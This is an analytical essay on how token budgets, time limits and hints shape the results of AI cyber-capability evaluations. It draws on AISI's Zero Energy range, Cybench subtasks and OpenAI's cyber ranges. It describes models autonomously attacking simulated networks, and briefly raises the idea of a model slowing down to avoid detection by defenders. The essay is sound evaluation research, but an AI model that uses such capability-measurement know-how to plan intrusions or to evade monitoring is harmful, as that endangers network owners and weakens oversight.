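The more recent models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost complete this range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, took 73.1 million tokens. A 50-million-token cap would have cut off at least half of those runs.

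The cost of the same number of tokens varies widely by model. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token run on an AISI range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. A token cap therefore doesn't correspond to a particular amount of spending by an attacker.

The Last Ones may also exaggerate the value of a long attempt. It has no active defenders and does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. On a monitored network, a model that needed 30 million tokens of trial and error would give defenders many chances to notice it.

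### Where a larger budget adds little

Outside cybersecurity, the evidence is mixed. McFadyen and colleagues ran the five benchmarks from the previous section with budgets well above those other evaluators usually publish. The gains below are averages across models, measured from the usual budget to the largest one tested. Where usual budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest of them.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest tested | Gain (points) |
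|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

SWE-Bench Pro shows one of the two smallest gains because the most generous evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens, and the models had nearly stopped improving by then. How much the budget seems to matter depends largely on the starting point, so an evaluator who starts much lower would see a larger effect. AISI, summarising the same project, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

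On HealthBench, raising the small usual budget of 16,000 tokens by a factor of 625 made almost no difference to scores. All six models had levelled off within the first 16,000. The tasks are medical conversations, and the models had no tools. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. A model advising a patient has no comparable test to run. McFadyen and colleagues say there could be other causes, including a scaffold that doesn't suit the task and a grader that can't distinguish good answers from better ones.

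(The gain from repeated submissions on HealthBench is compatible with this, because a model can probably submit several short answers within 16,000 tokens.)

The models also had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, but they gained 11.9 points, which doesn't quite fit AISI's explanation. Much of this gain seems to come from repeated submission, since the models used the extra tokens mostly on many short answers. They gained 15.5 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when they did not. Scores on a dangerous-capability test that allows only one submission might rise much less with the same increase in tokens.

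The reasons attempts ended help explain the results on the two software benchmarks. When the models got no feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of attempts were stopped automatically because the model submitted three equivalent answers in a row, and only 8% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out, so raising the token cap could help a larger share of attempts there. The models might still have produced different answers on SWE-Bench Pro if the software had let them continue.

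The SWE-Bench Pro result does not hold for all software tasks either. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

### Did the cap cause the failure?

More tokens do not always help an attempt that ends at the cap. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Government AI institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models, identified only as E and F, on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and InterCode, a set of 79 that proved much easier. The models had ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes then doubled the cap for some runs, and estimated scores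 at smaller budgets by truncating completed runs after the fact.

When the institutes raised the token cap to 5 million, Model E's success rate on Cybench barely changed, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Seah and colleagues concluded that Model E was using its tokens unproductively and would have continued to do so with a larger budget. An evaluator who saw only the 81% figure would probably have blamed the cap for the failures.

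Model F, by contrast, reached the token cap in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, so a higher cap would not have helped in the rest. It often gave up long before the tokens ran out, using a command the scaffold provided for that purpose. The institutes found that adding instructions to reason more had no significant effect, but they did not test removing the command.

On Cybench, both models' success rates were almost flat early in the budget, barely reaching 5% by 150,000 tokens, and rose little after that. On InterCode, Model F succeeded in more than half of its attempts within 125,000 tokens. For both models and both sets of tasks, extra tokens had mostly stopped helping before 1 million.

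These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that more tokens mean more success. If Model E had followed the pattern in AISI's illustration, one doubling would have added about five points. E and F may resemble the older models that AISI saw level off early, but Seah and colleagues don't identify them or give their release dates. The exercise also stopped at 5 million tokens, below the range in which AISI saw its late successes. So although it is good evidence that a larger budget can fail to help a particular model, we can infer little from it about what the best current models would do with 50 million tokens.

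In other cases the limit causes the whole failure. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined SecEval, a set of 2,189 questions on security knowledge. SecEval's software allowed only five output tokens per answer, presumably because an answer is only a few letters. But the service used to run GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16 tokens, so every request failed. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

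This is the largest effect of a token limit in this section, but it occurred because GPT-5.4 never ran at the 5-token limit, not because the model became capable between 5 and 16 tokens. The problem is obvious in the saved responses but can't be detected from a success curve.

Berriche and colleagues found a similar fault in another test, RedSage-Bench, where the software ended each response at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software cut it off before it gave an answer. When they removed the rule and allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, its score rose by 85.9 points. These tests measured knowledge and had short answers, but such a fault could be harder to notice in a long hacking task, where a failed attempt leaves many pages of plausible output.

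### Time horizons at different budgets

AISI often summarises a model's cyber ability as an 80% time horizon. This is how long a task takes a human expert when the model succeeds at tasks of that length 80% of the time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 80%. With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

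A larger budget lengthens the time horizon because fewer runs are cut off before they succeed. AISI found that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to about 14 hours for the best models.

The 14-hour figure is rough. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI extended the fitted curve beyond the tasks it had tested. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, since a larger budget can only add successes.

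The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper when the same models had 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. Over 180 days, the horizon would grow 12- to 23-fold at the higher budget and four- to sixfold at the lower one.

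(AISI's better-known figure, a doubling every 4.7 months, is also for 2.5 million tokens. It covers a longer period, from late 2024 to February 2026, and leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both did better than that trend predicted.)

### Why AISI keeps a low cap

AISI knows that capping each attempt at 2.5 million tokens understates what current models can do. It still used that cap in a later comparison of open and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks, again giving each model five attempts.

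One reason is comparability with older models. AISI's results on its easier tasks go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for models up to Claude Opus 4 they come from runs of at most 2.5 million tokens. AISI can cut a new model's long runs down to that length, but it would have to rerun the older models to compare them at 50 million. The older models would probably gain little from the extra tokens, but AISI can't measure the gain without new runs.

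The other reason is that AISI needs some failures to measure a horizon. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, however long, its success rate never falls to 80%, so the fitted curve doesn't give a horizon. AISI said in its analysis of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate horizons. Its later estimates at 50 million tokens use a penalised fit, a statistical method that can keep an estimate finite when there are very few failures. Longer tasks would solve the problem more directly, but they are expensive to build and to time with human experts.

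Both reasons justify the low cap for tracking a trend, but they don't make the resulting horizon a good estimate of what a determined attacker could do with a model, and AISI doesn't present it as one. The trend itself holds only for that budget, since the slope differs at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at equal budgets across a wide range of budgets, which would keep the comparison fair and show where the models diverge.

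The low cap of 2.5 million tokens is also becoming less useful for measurement, because the strongest models now almost never fail under it, even on tasks that would take an expert a full working day. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt under the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

AISI now also tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve new tasks. This budget would have to be revised regularly, because a cap that was high enough for one generation of models may be too low for the next.

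## What does a limit on clock time do to the result?

A wall-clock limit ends an attempt after a set amount of real time, however much work the model has done. Token counts depend on what the model reads and writes, but elapsed time also depends on how fast the developer's servers run the model, how long it waits for its tools, and how many copies of it work at once. The same limit can therefore stop one model halfway through a task and leave another with time to spare.

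Serving speeds differ widely. The AI newsletter Latent Space measured GPT-6 Astra at 33 tokens per second before its general release. OpenAI planned to offer the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second on chips from the company Cerebras, according to the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*. Suppose a task takes a million tokens of writing and two hours of waiting for programs to run:

| | 33 tokens per second | 750 tokens per second |
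|---|---|---|
| Writing | 8.4 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Waiting for tools | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 10.4 hours | 2.4 hours |

Under a six-hour limit, the slower model fails and the faster one passes, although both would have done the same work. Writing 23 times as fast makes the whole attempt only about four times as fast, because the tools take as long as before. On a task that consists mostly of compiling software or waiting for an automated search, neither serving speed nor a token budget would make much difference.

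Some evaluations set no time limit on the whole attempt but limit how long parts of it can run. McFadyen and colleagues capped attempts by tokens and stopped any tool call that ran for more than 180 seconds, returning an error to the model. A model that needed a ten-minute computation would have had to split it up or run it in the background.

Parallel agents loosen a time limit and tighten a token limit. Latent Space often had 20 to 50 agents at work on a task, all managed by one main Astra agent. If a single agent needs T hours, and a share f of the work can be divided equally among n agents, the elapsed time is

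T × (1 − f + f/n)

If 80% of a 40-hour job can be divided among agents, 20 agents would finish it in 9.6 hours. They would use at least as many tokens as one agent, and probably more, because each has to read the background to its part of the job. Astra's first working attack on a real browser took 29 hours with up to 64 subordinate agents, so it may have taken as many as 1,856 agent-hours.

### Converting hours and turns into tokens

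McFadyen and colleagues wanted to compare their token budgets with other evaluators' limits. But TerminalBench limits time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task (median 15 minutes), and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, from 50 to 250.

They converted time limits to tokens using their own runs. For each attempt, they counted the tokens the model had used by the time the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these counts for each model, then took the median across models. On TerminalBench, 10 minutes came to about 1 million tokens and 3.3 hours to 7.3 million.

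A million tokens in ten minutes is nearly 1,700 per second, about 50 times the 33 per second that Latent Space measured for Astra. The difference is mainly because McFadyen and colleagues count input, and a server can read a long history much faster than it can write new text. At Astra's speed, a model writes only about 20,000 tokens in ten minutes. A time limit therefore mostly restricts writing and tool use, while a limit on total tokens can mostly restrict rereading.

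The conversion assumes that the original evaluators' servers and tools were as fast as AISI's. If they were half as fast, a ten-minute limit would have allowed roughly half as many tokens. It also assumes that a model works the same way with or without a deadline, though a model told it has 15 minutes might skip some of its checks. The final figure is a median across models, so it doesn't show how many more tokens faster models can generate in the same time.

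Token use also doesn't rise in proportion to the limit. On TerminalBench, a time limit 20 times as long allowed only about 7 times as many tokens, while on SWE-Bench Pro, 5 times as many turns used 34 times as many tokens. Perhaps many TerminalBench attempts ended on their own well before 3.3 hours. The time limits themselves are also uncertain, because a table in the same appendix gives TerminalBench's default as about 6 minutes and its maximum as 2 hours rather than 3.3.

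McFadyen and colleagues use the converted figures only as rough reference points, which seems right. They often had nothing to convert, because 47 of the 61 papers, system cards, leaderboards and other sources they checked gave no time limit and 57 gave no turn limit.

### Zero Energy

Time limits matter most when successful attempts take many hours, as they did on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two models have now solved it. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately build in a route through it. The model starts with a connection to the network but no passwords, and must gain administrative control of the research systems.

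The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had not expected any public model to finish the range in 2026.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 12 | 12 |
| Runs completed | 12 | 11 |
| Runs solved | 12 | 11 |
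| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security gives the median times and costs, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers of runs.

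The newer model was cheaper because it finished sooner. Median cost divided by median time was about $11 an hour for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra. These rates are approximate because the median cost and the median time may come from different runs. The fastest run cost a little over $9 an hour. On this range, a spending limit would have had much the same effect as a time limit.

GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 tokens per second. As on TerminalBench, that is far more than a single agent is likely to have written, so most of the tokens were probably input.

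### What a 12-hour or 24-hour cap would have changed

The medians and the fastest time are enough to put bounds on how many runs would have succeeded under a shorter limit:

| Cap | GPT-6.2 Astra (12 runs) | GPT-6 Astra (11 completed runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 12 | 11 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 6 to 12 | 0 to 5 | 0 |
| 12 hours | 1 to 6 | 0 to 5 | 0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median time over 12 runs was 15.4 hours, midway between its sixth- and seventh-fastest runs. At least six of its runs therefore took too long for a 12-hour cap, and at least six would fit within a 24-hour cap. GPT-6 Astra's median over 11 runs was 42.6 hours, the time of its sixth-fastest run, so at most five of its runs can have finished within 24 hours.

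With a 12-hour cap, AISI would still have found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve the range, but in at most half of its 12 attempts instead of all of them. If only the fastest run had finished within the cap, an evaluator who made three attempts would have had a 77% chance of seeing no success. With a five-hour cap, none of the 12 attempts would have succeeded.

The change could be larger for GPT-6 Astra. It solved the range in every completed run, but under either cap it might never have solved it, which would have made it look no better than Sol.

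Sol failed, so a shorter time limit would not have changed its result. More time could have helped only if Sol was still making progress when its attempts ended.

All these bounds assume that the models would have worked the same way under a deadline. They also apply only to the speed at which OpenAI ran the models during the test. If OpenAI had run GPT-6 Astra three times as fast, and tools had taken up little of the run time, its median run would have taken about 14 hours, well within a day.

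### Runs that did not finish

AISI's statement that the models solved the range in "every completed run" excludes one run of GPT-6 Astra, which an infrastructure problem cut short. Counting that run as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92% (11 of 12). Excluding it is reasonable because the interruption had nothing to do with the model's ability.

Leaving out an interrupted run could make the model look slightly faster than it is, because slow runs give the infrastructure more time to fail and so are more likely to go missing. GPT-6 Astra had one interruption in very roughly 470 hours of running, an estimate based on 11 runs at the median length. At that rate, a 15-hour run would have about a 3% chance of an interruption and a 100-hour run about 19%. With only one run missing, the effect on the median is probably small.

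An evaluator can't leave out runs in the same way when its own time limit stopped them. If five of GPT-6 Astra's 11 runs had finished within 24 hours, the success rate under a 24-hour cap would be 5 out of 11. Leaving out the other six would raise that to 5 out of 5, and the model would again have solved the range in "every completed run".

The testing period also limits how long a run can last. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so no run could have lasted more than 96 hours. AISI must have done some runs in parallel, because the median and fastest times imply a total of at least about 134 hours. An evaluator with one day of access could not have measured GPT-6 Astra's typical time.

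Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a 78% chance of success on each run would also get that result about 5% of the time.

### A better starting position than AISI intended

Both Astra models started closer to the goal than AISI had planned. An error in the range's router settings let them reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing hosts, though they still had no passwords. AISI called this "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an attacker had already got inside.

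The error removed a stage of the attack, so the intended version would probably have taken longer, and a 12-hour cap would have cut off more runs. If Sol started from the same position, which seems likely, the error doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol did not. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The difference in results should show how much the error helped.

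AISI nevertheless calls its results a "floor, not a ceiling", in a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. "Floor" is a fair description of what the models could do on this range, but it is less clearly true of a real company, because AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, used software updates from before September 2026, and had nobody defending the network.

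The lack of defenders matters especially for elapsed time, because an attacker inside a company's network has to finish before someone notices and responds, while one studying a copy of a program at home can wait 42 hours as easily as 15. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said that attacks like these would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. A security team that reliably expelled intruders within five hours would have stopped all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, if the model had worked at the same pace. But a model trying to avoid notice might work more slowly, which Zero Energy didn't test.

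A time limit is realistic when it matches a deadline an attacker would face, such as the time a security team takes to respond or a company takes to install an update. Otherwise it mostly reflects the evaluator's schedule and the speed of the developer's servers.

### Comparison with people working against the clock

AISI's and METR's time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. On METR's scale, according to The Decoder, training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. A model may need far less time than a person, or more. GPT-5.5 solved one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today, while AISI estimated that a human expert might need about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long.

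Giving people and models the same number of hours doesn't give them the same opportunity. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, compares people and models on an RNA design task. The human participants were told to spend two to three hours on it, while the models had two hours of tool calls, one million tokens and eight attempts.

The two time limits cover different things. A person's two to three hours include reading, thinking and waiting for programs to run. The models' two hours cover tool calls, and their thinking counts against the token budget instead. At 33 tokens per second, a model would take more than four hours to write half of its million tokens, on top of the two hours of tool calls. At 750 tokens per second, the writing would take 11 minutes.

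The token budget may also have run out long before the two hours did. On TerminalBench, models used about a million tokens, including input, in their first ten minutes. If Anthropic also counted input, and the design task involved a similar amount of rereading, the token budget ended many attempts before the time limit did. If the model mostly ran long calculations and wrote little, the time limit could have stopped it first. A reader can't tell which happened without knowing how many attempts ended at each limit.

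The model also had eight attempts, which gave it up to 16 hours of tool calls and eight million tokens in all if each attempt had the full allowance. How much this helped depends on how the evaluator combined the results. An average of eight attempts is a steadier estimate of the model's typical performance, but the best of eight is a much easier standard. If a model's attempts varied in exactly the same way as those of different people, its best of eight would typically beat about 92% of single human attempts, even though the model was no better than the people. A fair comparison would use the average for both, or give people eight tries as well.

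Anthropic also ran the task under a second condition that changed the time, the tokens and the supplied examples together, so any of the three could account for the gain in the models' results. More time lets a model run longer calculations, and more tokens let it try and revise more designs. Examples are a kind of hint, since they can show the model what a good design looks like. The changes may also interact. For example, a model might be able to use the examples only when it has enough tokens to study them.

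Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight conditions. An evaluator can answer part of the question without running all eight by cutting the longer runs off at the shorter limits and scoring the best design the model had produced by then. If those runs still did better than the original ones, the examples probably helped. This works only if the evaluator saved the intermediate designs, and if the model worked as it would have under the shorter limits. A model given many hours might spend the first two studying the examples, and its score at the two-hour mark would make them look useless.

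## What do hints and supplied information do to the meaning of a pass?

A hint is information that shortens the path to a solution. Extra time or tokens leave the task as it was, but a hint does part of it for the model, so a pass with a hint is evidence of a narrower ability. How narrow depends on how much the evaluator gives away:

| The evaluator supplies | A pass shows that the model can |
|---|---|
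| Only a goal | Decide where to look, find a weakness and exploit it |
| A named target | Find and exploit a weakness in a program that someone else picked out |
| A description of the flaw | Turn a known flaw into a working attack |
| A plan or a list of subtasks | Carry out the steps of someone else's attack |
| Most of the solution | Understand, finish and run someone else's code |

Irregular's FrontierCyber gives only an objective, so it belongs at the first level. Most capture-the-flag tasks name the target, and ExploitGym describes the flaw.

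An evaluator can run CVE-Bench, a test built on real flaws in web applications, with either of two prompts. The "zero-day" prompt gives only a general description of the task, while the "one-day" prompt describes the flaw. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 90% with the zero-day prompt and no access to the source code, on flaws that OpenAI's experts consider fairly straightforward. Describing the flaws could therefore have added at most 10 points. A hint can raise the score more on a test where the unaided score is low.

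Some tests are hard to place on this scale. ExploitBench supplies the patch for each flaw but no input that triggers it, while ExploitGym by default supplies the triggering input but not the patch, so neither gives strictly more help than the other.

Answer options are hints too. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as open-ended ones to make them harder and more realistic. SecureBio's virology test keeps the options, but it lists four to ten statements per question and gives credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others. A random guess succeeds 1 time in 16 with four statements and 1 time in 1,024 with ten.

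Passing a test with help is weaker evidence of ability than passing without it, but failing despite the help is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. In one biology test, OpenAI gave Astra laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and asked it to predict the rest. OpenAI considers this task more constrained than an open-ended design problem, so a model that does badly on it probably can't do the more dangerous design work either. Astra scored 0.40 out of a possible 1, which is below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60.

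### Cybench's subtasks

Early models failed most security tasks, which made it hard to see how close they had come. To measure this, *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) broke professional-level tasks into subtasks. Each subtask is a question with a checkable answer, and the answer to the last one is always the flag. The model gets one answer per subtask and moves on whether or not it was right.

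On one task, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last. It missed the second, which asked which file contained the flaw. But the third question named that file, so GPT-4o could continue as if it had found the flaw itself.

Zhang and colleagues report three scores. The unguided score is the share of tasks on which the model captures the flag without subtasks, and the guided score is the share on which it captures the flag after going through the subtasks. The subtask score is the average share of subtask questions it answers correctly.

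| Model (one attempt per task) | Unguided | Guided | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Average of all eight models | 9.7% | 10.9% | 26.5% |

Subtasks helped surprisingly little. Four of the eight models did better with them, three did worse and one did the same. These mixed results are probably partly due to chance, since with only 40 tasks, each is worth 2.5 points. The models also had different step budgets with and without subtasks. An unguided model had 15 steps for the whole task, while a guided model had five per subtask, and so only five for the final attempt at the flag. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per task with each of four scaffolds, the guided score was higher in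 six of the eight comparisons and equal in the other two.

o1-preview answered the most subtask questions correctly but captured the flag on only 4 of the 40 tasks, so it often identified the right step without being able to complete the attack. On the hardest task, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, the subtasks pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out. GPT-4o did capture the flag with subtasks on a task that took people 52 minutes, whereas no model without subtasks solved a task that took people more than 11 minutes.

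Later evaluators have often used Cybench without the subtasks. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored models only on whether they captured the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.0% with a different scaffold and 40 turns per attempt, higher than its single-attempt scores in 2024 with or without subtasks. It may have been a later version of the model, but the extra turns and new scaffold could easily have made more difference than the hints.

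### OpenAI's cyber ranges, with and without hints

OpenAI varied the amount of help more systematically. In April 2025, in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI introduced two cyber-range scenarios. Online Retailer simulates the network of a small shop, and the model must reach sensitive data in its cloud storage. Simple Privilege Escalation has only two computers and is deliberately easier. OpenAI ran both in three configurations:

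- Normal, with only the goal and a key for logging in to the first machine
- With Hints, which adds a rough plan
- With Solver Code, which supplies part of a program that solves the scenario

No model solved either scenario in the first two configurations. When given solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. Older OpenAI models still struggled on Online Retailer, partly because they didn't always read the code properly.

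OpenAI also tracked milestones, such as finding a particular password. Without help, the models found some of the relevant servers on Online Retailer but got little further. With the rough plan, they reliably found the login page and the password, then got stuck looking for a way to run their own code on the web server. Solver code got o3 and o4-mini past that point. Once the models had a plan, therefore, their main weakness was exploiting the server, which the pass rate of zero could not show.

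Milestones can also mislead. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on the same scenarios in July 2025, the agent found the web server's username more often than other models did. OpenAI thinks the agent probably guessed the name rather than breaking into the server where it was stored. OpenAI also omitted some necessary steps from the milestones because its software could not reliably detect them.

Over the following months, OpenAI's models solved Online Retailer with less and less help:

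| Help supplied | Models that solved Online Retailer | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Partial solver code | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 |
| A rough plan | gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 |
| None mentioned | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and two GPT-5.2 models | December 2025 |

The August result is odd because the smaller model did better. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking solved no scenarios unaided and only occasionally solved two of the easier ones with hints. With hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved four scenarios, including Online Retailer. OpenAI thinks the likely reason is that gpt-5-thinking typically stopped sooner. If so, a plan helps little if the model stops before carrying it out, and how much a hint helps depends on the other allowances.

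The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), where a pass means at least one success in 16 attempts. OpenAI mentions no hints there, so the runs were presumably unaided.

The failures in the earlier cards also rest on few attempts. ChatGPT agent failed Simple Privilege Escalation in all 16 unaided attempts in July, then solved it once in 30 attempts when OpenAI tested it again in August. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time. A model reported as unable to solve the challenge without solver code may therefore be able to do so occasionally.

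OpenAI also reported pass@12 for the unaided and hinted runs but pass@1 for runs with solver code. A model that succeeded on half its attempts in every configuration would score 50% with solver code and almost 100% without it. This made no difference while the unaided scores were zero, but comparing later scores directly would be misleading.

### Putting a number on help

A 2024 Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities also used milestones, and it measured how much human help a model needed. A simple calculation shows how an evaluator can do both.

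Suppose an attack has four stages. The evaluator starts the model at the beginning of each stage, supplying whatever the earlier stages would have produced, and measures how often it completes that stage. The rates are 80%, 50%, 5% and 90%. The chance of completing the whole attack unaided is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 1.8%

In 20 ordinary attempts, the evaluator would have a 70% chance of seeing no success. The results for each stage show that the third is the obstacle. A hint that completes it would raise an attempt's overall chance of success from 1.8% to 36%.

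When a person helps during an attempt, the evaluator can count the choices that person makes. Choosing one of N options supplies log2(N) bits. If a supervisor twice picks the best of eight actions the model has proposed, and once the best of four, the supervisor has supplied 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 bits. If only one option would have worked each time, a model choosing at random would get all three choices right once in 2^8, or 256, attempts on average.

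This puts hints and attempts on the same scale. With 256 fresh attempts and no supervisor, the model would have a 63% chance of making the right choices at least once. The hint for stage three made success 20 times as likely, so it is worth log2(20), or about 4.3 bits. An attacker who can retry easily and recognise success might therefore manage without the expert, but not if a login page locks after a few guesses.

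The 8 bits are probably an overestimate of the help needed, because a capable model chooses better than at random. A written plan is harder to measure, since nobody has listed the alternatives it rules out. The stage-by-stage calculation also assumes that there is only one route and that success at each stage doesn't depend on how the model got there. A model that starts fresh at stage three may benefit from a clear memory, but it lacks anything useful it would have noticed in the earlier stages.

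### Published write-ups as hints

After a capture-the-flag contest, participants often publish write-ups explaining how they solved the challenges. Zhuo and colleagues tested how much these write-ups help models. They matched write-ups to 150 of the 658 challenges in CTF-Dojo, a collection built for training security agents, and removed any flags from the text. They then ran six models with and without a matching write-up in the prompt.

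The average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217, or from about 26% to 33%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest absolute gain, from 36.2% to 46.4%. The smallest model, Qwen3-14B, had the largest relative gain, from 12.9% to 21.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a write-up, because 508 of the challenges had none. If the results on those stayed the same, all 49 extra successes came from the other 150, a gain of about 33 percentage points. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same calculation gives about 45 points. (Some of the difference may be luck, since models don't solve exactly the same tasks each time.)

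The result supports OpenAI's decision to report capture-the-flag scores without web browsing in the o3 and o4-mini system card. The challenges were public, so scores with browsing would have partly reflected access to solution write-ups.

### Why a pass with hints can still matter

A model that passes only when it gets a particular piece of information can presumably do the rest of the task, so the hint identifies what is missing. In OpenAI's Binary Exploitation scenario, for example, the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and then break in. OpenAI found that earlier models succeeded only when given the exact memory addresses needed for the attack. That result was a reason to expect an unaided pass once models got better at reverse engineering, and GPT-5.3-Codex later passed without the addresses.

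A score with hints also shows what a model could do for someone who already knows part of the answer. OpenAI says in the Astra system card that most security research with AI agents involves a person who directs the agent, shares knowledge with it and steers it away from dead ends. For a user like that, the score with hints may be more relevant than the score without them.

The meaning of a pass with a hint depends on who could supply the hint. Anyone can find a public write-up, and an experienced attacker could probably draft a rough plan for a network like Online Retailer. But a person who had the memory addresses in Binary Exploitation would already have done much of the hardest work, and someone with most of the solver code would hardly need the model.

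In August 2025, OpenAI judged that gpt-5-thinking-mini's range results fell short of significant cyber risk, partly because the model needed "a nontrivial amount of aid" on all but the easiest scenario. This need for help is a fair reason to doubt that the model could attack a network on its own, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could help a competent attacker, who might be able to supply the aid.

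Training on hinted passes can also teach a model to pass without hints. Zhuo and colleagues collected write-ups mainly for this purpose. They used the write-ups to get more successful runs, deleted the write-up text from the records, and trained Qwen3 models on 486 of the runs. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score on three other sets of security tasks, all attempted without write-ups, rose from 20.3% to 31.9%. Not all of that gain came from hints, because many of the 486 runs succeeded without them. But a developer or attacker who can retrain a model may not have to keep supplying the same help.

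### A test in which the supervisors could give no ideas

A pass with hints can't establish that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model can reach it by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention", or by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI designed its expert-led test of GPT-6 Astra around this requirement. OpenAI's security experts supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not give it knowledge or ideas or steer its research. Astra received an objective, the target's source code and builds, and common research tools.

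Source code is a form of supplied information that makes flaws easier to find. If the products are open-source, this advantage is realistic, because an attacker could download the same files. Outsiders can't check whether they are open-source, because OpenAI withheld the product names to protect systems that may still be vulnerable.

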